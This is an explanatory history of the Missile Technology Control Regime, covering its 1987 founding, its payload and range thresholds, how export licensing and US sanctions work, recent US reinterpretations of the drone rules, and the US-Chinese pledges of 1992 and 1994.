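# The Missile Technology Control Regime: its founding in 1987 and how China was brought to follow its rules

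## How seven governments agreed on missile export controls, 1982 to 1987

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal, non-treaty arrangement among governments to control missile exports. Its members, known as partners, agree to restrict exports of rockets and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, along with the parts, machinery and know-how for making them. Each government applies common Guidelines to a common list of items, the Annex, under its own export laws. The United States, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom announced the arrangement on 16 April 1987, after more than four years of talks. At first it covered only systems for delivering nuclear weapons; the partners extended it to chemical and biological weapons in 1993.

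A ballistic missile is a rocket that fires its engines early in flight and then coasts to its target along an arc. A space launch vehicle is a rocket that puts satellites into orbit. The two have nearly everything in common, including engines, guidance systems and the factories that make them, so a country that can build one already has most of what it needs to build the other.

Many of the parts are also dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. *Arms Control* (1990), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, points out that flight controls and avionics go into civilian aircraft and satellites as well as missiles. Governments control this trade through export licences. A firm that wants to ship a listed item abroad applies for a licence, and officials ask what the item can do, who will receive it and whether it might end up elsewhere. They then approve the sale,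 refuse it, or ask the receiving government for a written promise about how the buyer will use the item.

### Rockets built from imported parts

During the 1970s the Soviet Union sold finished Scud-B missiles, with a range of about 280 km, to several Arab states. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, argued that Washington was more concerned about the progress Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India were making on their own rockets. All five also had nuclear programmes that US officials suspected of having military aims. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, listed the events that increased this concern. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, and Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979. India tested its SLV-3 satellite launcher in July 1980, and a West German company tested a rocket in Libya in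 1981.

All five programmes needed foreign components, production equipment and advice, which only a handful of industrial countries could supply, chiefly France, Italy, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Much of what they bought did not look like missile equipment. In its annual report for 1980, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that a buyer could acquire American missile technology "component by component, ostensibly for civilian purposes", through normal commercial licensing. The Commerce Department, which licenses dual-use goods, had no regulatory basis for stopping such sales to countries outside the Soviet bloc until April 1987, according to an earlier GAO report.

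The dependence on imports suggested that existing export controls were inadequate but that tighter ones could work. If a few countries held the necessary technology, they could withhold it.

### From NSDD-70 to the announcement

The United States had already acted alone in 1972, when it banned the export of space launch technology and offered foreign governments launches at cost instead. Under President Carter, officials in the State Department and the disarmament agency began to outline a wider missile regime, and in 1981 the Reagan administration set up a task force on the problem.

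The result was National Security Decision Directive 70 (NSDD-70), which Ronald Reagan signed on 30 November 1982. The directive, the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982), prohibited exports that would contribute to a foreign country's strategic missile programme. It also controlled dual-use goods when they seemed likely to reach an identified missile project. The president could exempt friends and allies case by case, and the directive itself exempted the United Kingdom, with which Washington already cooperated on nuclear weapons. Reagan also told his officials to find out what other countries were selling and to seek their cooperation in restricting it, since buyers would have turned to other suppliers if only the United States had banned sales.

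In the declassified directive, Reagan warned that an "ostensibly civil" launcher programme could produce nuclear-capable missiles. But he also told agencies to approve, in general, dual-use exports that clearly served a peaceful programme and gave a missile programme no more than marginal help. This is less strict than Bowen's reading of the directive as an order to control civilian rocketry as tightly as military rocketry. The question of how to treat satellite launchers was therefore still partly unsettled when the negotiations began.

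American officials approached the British first, in late 1982 or early 1983. The other five members of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, followed, and all seven held their first joint meeting on the controls in June 1983. By March 1985 they had a consensus, and they agreed to start applying the controls before making them official. Ozga attributes the delay in announcing them to France, which wanted American concessions over the Treaty of Rarotonga, the 1985 agreement that made the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone while France was still testing weapons there. The seven settled the wording of the Guidelines in December 1986 and exchanged diplomatic notes the next April. TIME remarked on the "extraordinary secrecy" of the process. Even at the end, France, Italy and West Germany issued no formal statement that they were taking part.

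Richard Speier, who joined the Pentagon in 1982 to start its non-proliferation office and spent ten years on the regime, wrote the fullest insider's account, but he is not neutral. In the foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), Vann Van Diepen, who later ran the interagency work on the regime from the State Department, praises the account but says it reflects a dislike of that department. Speier also shows his partisanship in an essay in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, written partly about Brazil, which was developing a satellite launcher. He complains that "Brazilophiles" inside the US government repeatedly tried to "pull the teeth" of the regime during the negotiations.

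A State Department officer who worked on the early talks remembered things differently in the blog post *MTCR* (2018). By his account, the trouble came from Speier's superior Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls. Perle wanted a regime much tougher than the allies would accept, and he doubted that the allies could enforce even a mild one. The State Department was caught between him and them. Perle was having the same dispute in COCOM, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. One morning the officer went to ask Bill Root, the department's COCOM chief, about using the committee's control list as a model for the missile list. A call from Perle interrupted them, and they agreed to continue after lunch, but by the time the officer came back Root had retired.

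The officer was recalling events from some three decades earlier, and he had moved to another post before the talks ended. He also believed that Reagan had left office by the time the seven governments agreed, but Reagan still had 21 months to serve. His account is still a useful check on Speier's, because each man blames the other's department.

### 500 kilograms, 300 kilometres

Reagan's directive covered missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead "a significant distance", a phrase too vague for licensing officers to use when judging an application. The seven governments agreed instead that the strictest controls would apply to any unmanned system that could carry a payload of 500 kg or more over a distance of 300 km or more.

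The payload figure was an estimate of the lightest warhead that a country new to nuclear weapons could build. Its first weapons are likely to be crude and therefore heavy, so a rocket that can't lift half a tonne is of little use to it. The range figure of 300 km was chosen to match the strategic distances in the most compact regions where a nuclear missile war seemed possible, and Bowen takes this to mean mainly the Middle East. In a background paper that Ozga cites, the Canadian government said the range was also chosen because it was a convenient and achievable figure around which to build international controls.

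These limits left much of the missile trade unrestricted. Anti-tank and air-defence missiles fall well below them, and Speier thought many of these were stabilising because they help a defender against a stronger attacker. The seven governments also excluded manned aircraft, although these can carry nuclear bombs. An administration official told reporters when the regime was announced that missiles offered far greater speed and surprise, and that comparable controls were not feasible for an aircraft market worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The limits were set with nuclear warheads in mind, so they did not cover the much smaller rockets that can carry chemical or biological ones.

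### The satellite launcher problem

Disagreement over space launch vehicles held up the talks for about 18 months. The United States argued that controls on ballistic missiles would achieve very little if they exempted satellite launchers, because a buyer could order a launcher and replace the satellite with a warhead.

The other governments saw the engineering point but objected that controls on launchers would reach far into ordinary industrial trade, strain relations with developing countries that wanted space programmes, and threaten joint projects already under way. The Europeans worried particularly about the European Space Agency, whose members built different parts of a launcher, shipped them around Europe for assembly and sent the finished rocket to South America for launch. A missile regime might require a licence application for every border crossing.

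"In the end, all seven governments yielded to the laws of physics," Speier wrote. That description of the Annex is largely right. The summary that accompanied the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987) lists space launch vehicles in the same entry as ballistic missiles. Both are in the most sensitive category, with a strong presumption that governments will refuse to export them.

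The Guidelines themselves take a softer line, stating in their first paragraph that they are "not designed to impede national space programs", as long as those programmes could not contribute to nuclear delivery systems. Read literally, the condition cancels the assurance, because any launcher above the threshold could contribute. But a government that wanted to sell could cite the first half of the sentence. The governments had argued for 18 months before agreeing on the text, and they still read it somewhat differently. In 1989 France proposed to transfer technology from its Viking rocket engine to Brazil, and a French embassy spokesman maintained that the agreement explicitly permitted such transfers under certain circumstances, with safeguards to keep the use peaceful. US officials replied that Brazil had a history of developing military rockets from its civilian space programme.

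### Why there was no treaty

The two American insiders also differ on this. According to the State Department officer, Perle wanted a strict treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons. The other G7 governments refused. Developing countries already resented the NPT for letting the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals, and a missile version would offend them again. The allies were more receptive to an informal group of suppliers. They were also tired of American pressure in COCOM and did not want a second forum for it.

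Speier, who worked for Perle, presents informality as a choice made on the merits. He argued that many missiles are acceptable, unlike nuclear or chemical weapons, and that the same component may go into an acceptable missile or an unacceptable one. He thought officials therefore needed room for judgement, which a treaty would replace with fixed rules and, before long, an organisation to interpret them. Parties to a treaty also tend to treat whatever it does not forbid as allowed. He worried most about what states would demand in return for joining a universal treaty. The NPT promised states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology in return for their restraint. Under a missile treaty, he expected such states to ask for satellite launchers, the technology that the regime existed to withhold.

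Speier wrote this in the mid-1990s to attack proposals for a global missile treaty, so he had good reason to make the founders' decision look deliberate. The officer's version better explains why a treaty was never achievable. Speier's arguments are still strong, especially the one about launchers, and they help explain why the partners didn't write a treaty later.

The seven governments adopted what GAO called "a set of identical, national policies". Each kept the final say over its own exports and gained no power over the others' exports. The common list was also commercially attractive because, as the White House (1987) noted in its announcement, identical rules would keep any of the seven from gaining an advantage by selling what the others had refused.

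### Why Moscow and Beijing stayed outside

The Soviet Union dominated the trade in complete missiles in the 1970s and 1980s but took no part in the talks. The official American explanation was that the subject was complicated, so it made sense to settle the rules among close allies and invite others afterwards. The Canadian government added that the participants were the major suppliers of missile-related technology and so were best placed to work out common controls. The Canadian explanation can't be complete, because the Soviet Union would have qualified by the same standard.

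Bowen considers another explanation more probable. Moscow earned money and political influence from its missile exports, and US officials expected it to be uninterested in the talks or even hostile to them. The negotiations had also begun before 1985, at a low point in US-Soviet relations. Bowen quotes no document that records these motives, but his inference fits the timing. It also doesn't really contradict the official reason, because starting without Moscow was practical if it was likely to obstruct the talks.

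China became a serious concern for Washington only in March 1988, when its sale of long-range missiles to Saudi Arabia came to light, so it probably did not look like a major supplier during the negotiations. In the 1987 announcement, the White House welcomed "the adherence of all states", but Moscow and Beijing both concluded that the regime was aimed at them. The United States opened separate talks with each in 1988.

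### The first test: Condor II

The regime's first serious trouble came from within its own membership. Argentina had started a small missile, Condor I, in 1979 with West German help. After Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, its air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. Condor II was meant to carry 500 kg about 1,000 km, far above the new threshold. Iraq agreed to pay more than three-quarters of the cost, and Egypt acted as go-between. Argentine officials described the rocket as a space project.

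The technology came from Western Europe, where about twenty firms contributed, along with more than 150 engineers, according to NTI, a US non-proliferation organisation. Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB) of West Germany worked on guidance and on fitting the system together, SNIA-BPD of Italy supplied motors, and Sagem of France supplied guidance and control equipment. The governments of these three countries were the ones that had made no formal statement in April 1987. All three had agreed two years earlier to start applying the controls.

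Yet the work continued, and by 1990 Argentina had built five prototypes. *3rd World Missiles Linked to German, Italian Firms*, a Los Angeles Times article from early 1989, quoted administration officials who believed that the German firm MBB and the Italian firm SNIA were still sending people and equipment through intermediaries so that they could deny involvement. One intermediary, Consen, was based in Switzerland, which had not joined the regime. The Pentagon imposed its own penalty on SNIA, barring it from business with two American defence companies for six months. Accounts differ on why the Pentagon lifted the ban in April 1988. Ozga writes that Italy had addressed US concerns, while the newspaper suggested that the Reagan administration wanted SNIA for its missile defence programme.

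The project then collapsed quickly, mostly for other reasons. Iraq withdrew its money in 1989. Egypt left the same year, after US prosecutors charged an Egyptian-born scientist, Abdelkader Helmy, with conspiring to smuggle missile materials out of the United States. Carrying on alone would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion. Prices there were rising by 40 per cent a month, and the missile's guidance system still did not work. In September 1989 US officials told Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, that he risked losing American credits if he kept the missile. He cancelled the Consen contract in August 1990 and, according to a CIA report cited by FAS, had officially ended the programme by that November.

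The regime had little direct part in ending Condor II. Lost funding, technical failure, an American criminal case and an American threat would probably have ended the project without any Guidelines. The regime did give Washington a promise to which it could hold its allies, and the partners discussed Condor at their first policy meeting, in Rome in September 1988. The following summer, the Italian authorities charged nine former SNIA employees with illegal exports. The evidence of a direct effect is better in Brazil, whose air force said in March 1988 that the restrictions had made it impossible to build its satellite launcher before 1992. But the Brazilian programme was also short of money, and foreign export controls were a convenient excuse.

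Speier claimed a larger role for the regime in Argentina. Applicants for membership had to give up the programmes that the regime targeted, and he thought this helped to persuade Argentina to dismantle Condor. The prospect of membership does little to explain why Menem cancelled the missile in 1990, because his government announced its interest in joining only in 1991. It may well explain why Argentina then destroyed so much of Condor II. The government scrapped the hardware and tore down the factory over the next two years, while the United States offered advanced computers and nuclear technology, and Argentina became a partner in 1993.

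## What the rules require and what adherence means

The extension to chemical and biological weapons took effect in 1993, the year Argentina joined. The partners had agreed on it in 1992, and the United States applied the revised text from 7 January 1993, according to the U.S. Government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers*. The revision kept the threshold of 500 kg and 300 km but added that a government should presume against selling a missile of any size if it judges that the buyer wants it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

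The Guidelines run to only eight paragraphs, which are easiest to follow in the order in which a licensing officer would need them.

### From the application to the decision

The officer first looks for the item in the Annex. The 2016 edition, which the US government's handbook MTCR (2017) explains for officials, has 17 entries. Items 1 and 2 make up Category I, which covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km, their major subsystems, and the factories and technology for making them. Category II covers the rest, from propellants and navigation instruments to test stands and stealth materials. It also includes complete rockets and drones that can fly 300 km or more but can't carry 500 kg that far.

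A few recurring phrases determine how much civilian trade the entries cover. Under the 1994 Annex, equipment "specially designed" for a missile has no other function or use. Equipment "usable in" a missile need only be suitable for one, even if its maker never had missiles in mind. Any memory circuit built to military specifications, for example, would count as usable in a guidance system. A system that contains a Category I item also falls into Category I, unless that item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated.

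An item not listed in the Annex may still need a licence. In 2003 the partners agreed that each must have "catch-all" controls. If the authorities have warned a firm that its unlisted product may be meant for a system to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the firm must apply for a licence. If the firm knows this without a warning, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require one.

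The officer next considers the buyer. The MTCR Guidelines list six factors, including the state of the recipient's missile and space programmes, how much the item would contribute to them, and whether the stated use is believable. The risk that terrorists might obtain the item was added to the list after the 1993 text. MTCR membership gives a buyer no formal advantage. The partners have agreed that none of them is entitled to another's technology, and they are supposed to show the same restraint towards each other as towards outsiders.

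When a partner refuses to export a listed item, it notifies the other partners, and any of them considering a similar sale must consult the one that refused. It may still approve the sale afterwards, but this "no-undercut" rule prevents a buyer from quietly taking a rejected order to another partner. The rule does not cover refusals of unlisted items, although many governments take those into account.

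If the item could contribute to a delivery system, the recipient's government must promise before the sale that the buyer will use it only for the stated purpose. It must also promise that the buyer will not modify or copy the item, or resell the item, its copies or anything derived from it, without the exporting government's consent.

Category I exports, including satellite launchers, face the strong presumption of denial whatever their purpose. The same presumption applies to any listed item, and any missile, listed or not, that the exporting government believes is intended to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments may approve Category I exports only on "rare occasions". They must then get the assurances from the recipient government as a binding undertaking, and take responsibility themselves for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. The second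 condition is more demanding because the exporter remains responsible after delivery.

Partners will not authorise the transfer of Category I production facilities "until further notice", which is the regime's only absolute prohibition. Unlike a finished missile, a factory lets the buyer keep making missiles and perhaps sell them to others.

The decision on everything else is "the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government". The regime has no inspectors or secretariat, and the French foreign ministry circulates its papers. When one partner doubts another's decision, the two governments discuss it between themselves.

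### Classifying four exports

A ballistic missile that carries 500 kg for 600 km is clearly in Category I, under Item 1. Missiles just below the threshold are harder to classify. Governments can't rely on the advertised figures alone, because the Annex requires them to consider how range can be traded against payload. The same missile flies farther with a lighter warhead.

Fitting a lighter warhead can greatly increase a missile's range. A rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its mass after the fuel has burned. Over short distances, its range is roughly proportional to the square of that speed. Consider an idealised missile with 2,000 kg of propellant, 1,200 kg of structure and an exhaust speed of 2.4 km per second. With an 800 kg warhead, it weighs 4,000 kg full and 2,000 kg empty. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of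 gravity during the burn, it reaches about 1.66 km per second and lands some 280 km away. With a 500 kg warhead, its final speed rises to about 1.87 km per second and its range to about 355 km. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as a 280 km missile, but the officer should still classify it as Category I.

An individual rocket stage comes under Item 2 and is Category I if it can be used in a rocket above the threshold. The same rule applies to stages for satellite launchers. The 1994 Annex let governments treat certain subsystems, such as guidance sets for manned aircraft, as Category II if the buyer accepted limits on quantity and use, but it made no such allowance for stages. If the customer asks for the plant that makes the stage, the officer must refuse.

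Propellant chemicals are Category II, under Item 4. The 1994 list included ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen in many solid rocket fuels, and hydrazine at concentrations above 70 per cent. Hydrazine also powers the small thrusters on satellites, so an exporting government might well approve a satellite manufacturer's order with the usual assurances. It would apply the strong presumption of denial to an order from a missile programme that it suspected of having a nuclear purpose. Hydrazine diluted to 65 per cent would not be on the list, but a government that knew of the missile programme could still stop the shipment under its catch-all controls.

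The last case is a large surveillance drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Item 1 explicitly covers reconnaissance drones, armed or not, so under the regime's text this drone is as clearly Category I as the missile. But an American licensing officer would treat many such drones differently, because the US government has changed how it interprets the rules.

### How far one government can reinterpret the text

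Partners can amend the Annex only by consensus. In 2017 the United States began pressing them to relax the rules on drones, and in March 2018 it proposed treating those with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. Cruise missiles would have stayed under the stricter rule. The United States later offered to lower the limit to 700 km/h and exclude stealth drones from the change. After more than two years of talks, some partners still would not agree.

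In July 2020 the Trump administration relaxed its drone export policy on its own. Ortagus (2020), in *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*, announced for the State Department that the United States would use its "national discretion" over the presumption of denial to treat selected drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. This limit was higher than the one Washington had offered the other partners as a compromise. The Commerce Department adopted the change for dual-use drones the following January. According to BIS's *UAV Policy FAQs*, BIS officials now review these applications case by case "rather than under a policy of denial". The Biden administration kept the policy.

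The fullest defence came from Ford (2020), the Assistant Secretary of State responsible. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* argued that a presumption can by definition be overcome, like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, but that partners had come to treat this one as a ban. Ford also thought that the threshold from the 1980s had become a poor guide to danger, since it covered slow aircraft that nobody would choose for a nuclear strike. Partners were refusing to sell such drones while China, which was under no such restraint, took the market. Ford promised that officials would still examine each sale, demand assurances and refuse to export factories for making the drones.

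Ford is right that the text leaves room for exceptions, and the United States had already made some, exporting Category I drones to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). His comparison with a trial is weaker. A court sets aside the presumption of innocence after hearing evidence about one defendant, but the 2020 policy set aside the presumption of denial for a whole class of aircraft before any buyer had applied. That is hard to reconcile with "rare occasions".

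Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, raised a different objection in a 2018 speech quoted by the Congressional Research Service. He argued that if partners relaxed the rules for drones because armies now use them routinely, they could later make the same argument for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. The evidence favours Ford on the immediate danger, since RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. Later events make Van Diepen's worry about precedent look better founded.

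On 3 January 2025 President Biden signed a memorandum giving officials more flexibility to support Category I missiles and satellite launchers, as well as drones, in "certain partners with strong export control systems", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). Since 1993 Washington had generally declined to encourage other partners' military missile programmes unless it had supported them before 1987. In practice, it had generally exported only to the French and British strategic programmes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*. The memorandum kept a general policy against helping countries outside the regime obtain Category I military missiles. It also excluded complete production facilities able to make a Category I system independently.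 On its face, this exclusion is narrower than the ban in the Guidelines, which also covers factories for subsystems such as rocket stages.

On 15 September 2025, the Trump administration's State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quoted a US official as saying that the policy would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Reuters, 2025) linked the change to a request from Saudi Arabia, which is not an MTCR partner, for more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, which are large armed drones.

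This reading departs further from the text than the 2020 policy did. Ford had accepted that the presumption of denial applied to these drones and claimed only that the United States could overcome it. The comparison with fighter aircraft relies on an exemption that the Guidelines reserve for aircraft with a pilot on board. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further, describing the September change as modest and arguing for supplying selected countries with faster and more lethal American missiles as well as drones, which is close to the future Van Diepen warned against.

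No partner could appeal any of these decisions, because the Guidelines leave the judgement to the exporting government. But all the other partners, including Russia, have the same freedom, and Washington has made it harder to object if they use it.

### Partners and adherents

The regime's 35 partners attend its meetings, exchange intelligence about suspicious purchases, learn of each other's export refusals and decide together on changes to the list. A new partner can join only if all existing partners agree.

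Any other state may adhere, which means promising to apply the Guidelines from outside. The partners have invited such states to notify the French point of contact in writing that they have matching export controls. According to WorldECR's *Ringing the changes*, the promise is meant to include "any subsequent changes to the Annex or Guidelines". An adherent therefore commits itself to future decisions on which it has no vote. In return, the partners may brief it on changes, as they did after a meeting in 2009, when they explained recent amendments to officials from fifteen outside countries.

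The number of adherents depends on how formal a promise must be to count. MTCR's *Membership* page lists four: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* adds Israel, Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia as states that adhere less formally, and separately mentions that China has agreed to apply the Guidelines.

American law uses the word "adherent" in another sense. The definitions that follow the U.S. Code's *Notification of admittance of MTCR adherents* cover any country that participates in the regime, so every partner is a legal adherent. They also cover any country that controls missile exports to the regime's standards under an international understanding to which the United States is a party. A unilateral promise does not qualify, even if the government keeps it. Whether a country is a legal adherent determines whether American sanctions can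 apply to its companies.

### The sanctions law of November 1990

The regime has no means of enforcing its rules. A US law enacted on 5 November 1990 provides one by penalising foreign companies for missile trade, even if neither they nor their governments ever accepted the Guidelines.

The U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* requires the president to impose sanctions when he determines that a foreign person has knowingly traded in items on the Annex that contribute to missiles in a country that is not a legal adherent. Attempting or assisting such a trade also counts. The item must be one that would need American permission if it came from the United States. A "missile" here is a Category I system or another unmanned delivery system of similar capability, so the trade-off between range and payload can determine whether a company faces sanctions.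 The law would cover a pump for a 600 km missile, for example, but not the same pump for a short-range battlefield rocket.

The penalty for a Category II item lasts two years, during which the company can't receive American government contracts related to missile technology or licences to import such technology from the United States. The penalty for a Category I item lasts at least two years and covers all American government contracts and all licences for goods on the Munitions List, the US list of controlled military items. If the president finds that the trade substantially contributed to a missile programme in a country that is not a legal adherent, he must also bar the company's products from the American market. All of these penalties depend on the company wanting something from the United States, so a firm that sells only to Pakistan or Iran and buys nothing American has little to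 lose.

Legal adherents are exempt from most of these sanctions. The sanctions do not apply to a sale that a legal adherent's government has properly authorised, or to a sale to a buyer in such a country. If a firm breaks its own government's export law, the United States must not sanction it if that government prosecutes it to Washington's satisfaction. Suppose a French firm and a firm from an outside state sell the same component to the same missile programme, each with its own government's licence. The French firm is generally exempt, while the other faces sanctions. Congress narrowed the exemption in 1999, but this basic difference remains.

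The president can also waive sanctions by determining that a waiver is "essential to the national security of the United States". He must notify Congress in advance and explain why. The notice period was 20 working days until 1996, when Congress extended it to 45. The waiver made the law more useful in bargaining, since a president could impose a penalty and then offer to lift it in return for a promise.

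A state can easily replace a single sanctioned company, particularly if the government owns the whole industry. The original law allowed wider penalties in countries where it might be impossible to identify the government body responsible. In 1991 Senator Jesse Helms sponsored a broader provision. The annotated text of the U.S. Congress' *Arms Export Control Act* shows that his amendment replaced the earlier test with a reference to non-market economies, excluding former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. In the non-market economies covered, the sanctioned "person" includes all government activity related to missile production or affecting electronics, space systems and military aircraft. If one state company sold a Category II part, an entire state sector could therefore lose access to American missile-related technology.

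The amendment was aimed at countries like China and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Congress also changed "aircraft" in the earlier text to "military aircraft" so that US manufacturers could keep selling airliners to Chinese state companies.

The law turned a voluntary list into a standard that outsiders could be penalized for violating. It applies to the Annex as amended, so when the partners add an item, foreign companies can face American penalties for trading in it even though their governments had no say. An outside government can remove that risk either by joining the regime, which requires every partner's consent, or by reaching an understanding with Washington.

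Israel illustrates the difference between the regime's test for adherence and the American one. It is not a partner or one of the four adherents listed on the regime's website, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it as adhering to the Guidelines. Under the 1990 law, an Israeli company with a valid export licence has the same basic exemption from sanctions as a French one if Israel's promise to follow the Guidelines rests on an understanding with the United States. If Israel had only announced that it would follow them, its companies would remain exposed to sanctions.

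## Three exchanges of sanctions relief for Chinese pledges, 1991 to 2000

In 1987 China secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 36 DF-3 missiles for an estimated $3 billion to $3.5 billion. The DF-3 can fly at least 2,500 km, more than eight times the MTCR's threshold, and China designed it to carry a nuclear warhead. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Saudis turned to Beijing after the Reagan administration failed to persuade Congress to let them buy more American F-15 fighters. When the sale became public in 1988, both governments gave assurances that China had fitted the missiles with large conventional warheads instead.

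China was also developing two smaller missiles for export, both solid-fuelled and carried on trucks. The M-9 had a range of about 600 km. Syria is believed to have signed a contract for it and paid a deposit in 1988, but no public evidence showed that China delivered any. The M-11, with an advertised range of 280 km, was for Pakistan, which was close to having nuclear weapons. In April 1991 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had spotted M-11 launch vehicles in Pakistan.

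Beijing objected to special rules for missiles. "Limiting missile exports without limiting fighter plane exports is clearly a double standard," a Chinese vice foreign minister said in 1995 (quoted in Bowen). The regime exempted fighters, which Western states sold and which can also carry nuclear bombs. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal 1994) traces the objection to China's military position. China's air force flew mostly ageing copies of Soviet designs, so new fighters in Taiwan or India worried Beijing. A few more missiles in the Middle East did not, because China had long been within range of other countries' missiles and had no plans to send forces to that region. The United States did send forces there and was more concerned about missiles than fighters.

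There is still a reason to treat missiles differently from aircraft. Many countries could shoot down aircraft, but none of the likely targets had a reliable defence against missiles, so a threatened state might try to destroy the missiles before launch. Israel appeared to threaten such a strike on the Saudi DF-3s in 1988. China's foreign minister insisted that the missiles contributed to stability, but in the same statement he promised to support Arab states against a pre-emptive Israeli attack.

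### The letter of February 1992

In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced penalties for China's transfer of M-11 missile technology to Pakistan, under a sanctions law that Congress had passed the previous November. The penalties took effect in June against two state companies: China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, which sold missiles abroad, and China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sold satellite launches. The US government officially found that China had transferred components, not complete missiles, so the lighter Category II penalties applied. But it also refused licences for fast computers and for satellites that were to fly on Chinese rockets.

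China had only just entered the launch business, putting its first foreign satellite into orbit in April 1990. A 1989 agreement with Washington allowed it to launch nine American-built satellites by 1994, at roughly $40 million to $50 million each. Every satellite needed an American export licence. A separate US law, passed after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, already banned these exports, but the president could waive the ban in the national interest. In *China*, a study of American satellite exports, Kan (2003) counted 13 such waivers covering 20 satellite projects between 1989 and 1998. The missile sanctions were a further obstacle to these exports.

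China wanted the American sanctions lifted. Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing in November 1991, the most senior American official to do so publicly since Tiananmen. At a press conference with no Chinese official beside him, he announced that the Chinese "intend to observe the MTCR guidelines and parameters". He added that the Americans understood this to cover the M-9 and M-11 missiles. A Chinese spokesman described the promise as something China "may consider". When Washington asked for clarification, the foreign ministry replied that China "intends to abide" by the regime.

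The Bush administration wanted a written promise. Premier Li Peng did not provide one when he met Bush at the United Nations on 31 January 1992, but the next day Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent Baker a letter, which neither government published. Bush waived the sanctions on 23 March.

Outsiders could judge the promise only from the public statements around it. On 22 February the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China would follow the regime's guidelines and parameters once the United States had "effectively" lifted the sanctions. It did not mention the letter, the M-9 or the M-11. American officials gave inconsistent accounts of whether China had accepted the Annex. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, the State Department stated in a 1996 fact sheet that it had. But a Senate committee reported in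 2000 that the department had argued to Congress that China had accepted only the Guidelines. This matters for components because the Guidelines rely on the Annex to specify which ones governments should control. The letter did not make China a legal adherent, so its companies could still be sanctioned.

Newspapers citing leaked intelligence began reporting further shipments before the waiver. They described deliveries of M-11 guidance units to Pakistan and about 30 tons of solid-fuel chemicals to Syria. On 2 September 1992, Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Beijing considered this a breach of a 1982 communiqué in which Washington had agreed to reduce such sales gradually, and it suspended its participation in talks on limiting arms sales to the Middle East. In early December, newspapers reported that American analysts had seen perhaps two dozen M-11s in Pakistan.

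China was preparing to supply the M-11 to Pakistan long before Bush agreed to sell the F-16s. Pakistan's contract reportedly dated from 1988, and the launch vehicles had arrived by April 1991. Wolfsthal thought that China might have sent M-11 equipment to press Washington into cancelling the F-16 sale, which may explain the timing.

### The joint statement of October 1994

On 24 August 1993 the Clinton administration determined that China had shipped M-11 equipment to Pakistan, though again not complete missiles. It imposed sanctions on Pakistan's Ministry of Defence and 11 Chinese aerospace bodies, including a ministry and the national space agency. China threatened to abandon its commitment to the MTCR.

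Satellites were not on the Annex but some of their parts were, so the two-year ban on exporting Annex items to China threatened the launch business again. The American satellite makers Hughes and Martin Marietta objected at once and lobbied to exempt satellites, with the Commerce Department's support, and the chairman of Hughes asked Clinton to review the sanctions. A week after imposing them, the administration said it was ready to discuss lifting them. It later moved the licensing of three satellites from the State Department to the more sympathetic Commerce Department. According to Wolfsthal, this had no noticeable effect on Chinese behaviour. In July 1994 Clinton waived the Tiananmen ban for another satellite project while the missile sanctions were still in force, which gave Beijing further reason to think that it could wait them out.

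When Clinton met President Jiang Zemin in Seattle in November 1993, Jiang offered only to hold discussions and complained about the F-16s. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), a fact sheet on the eventual deal, dates the start of real negotiations to September 1994. On 4 October Qian and Secretary of State Warren Christopher signed a joint statement, and this time both governments published it.

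The United States agreed to lift the 1993 sanctions, and China agreed that once they were lifted it would not export "ground-to-ground missiles" that were "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg at least 300 km. For complete missiles, this pledge was stricter than the MTCR, which allows rare exceptions. The two governments also reaffirmed their commitments to the MTCR's guidelines and parameters.

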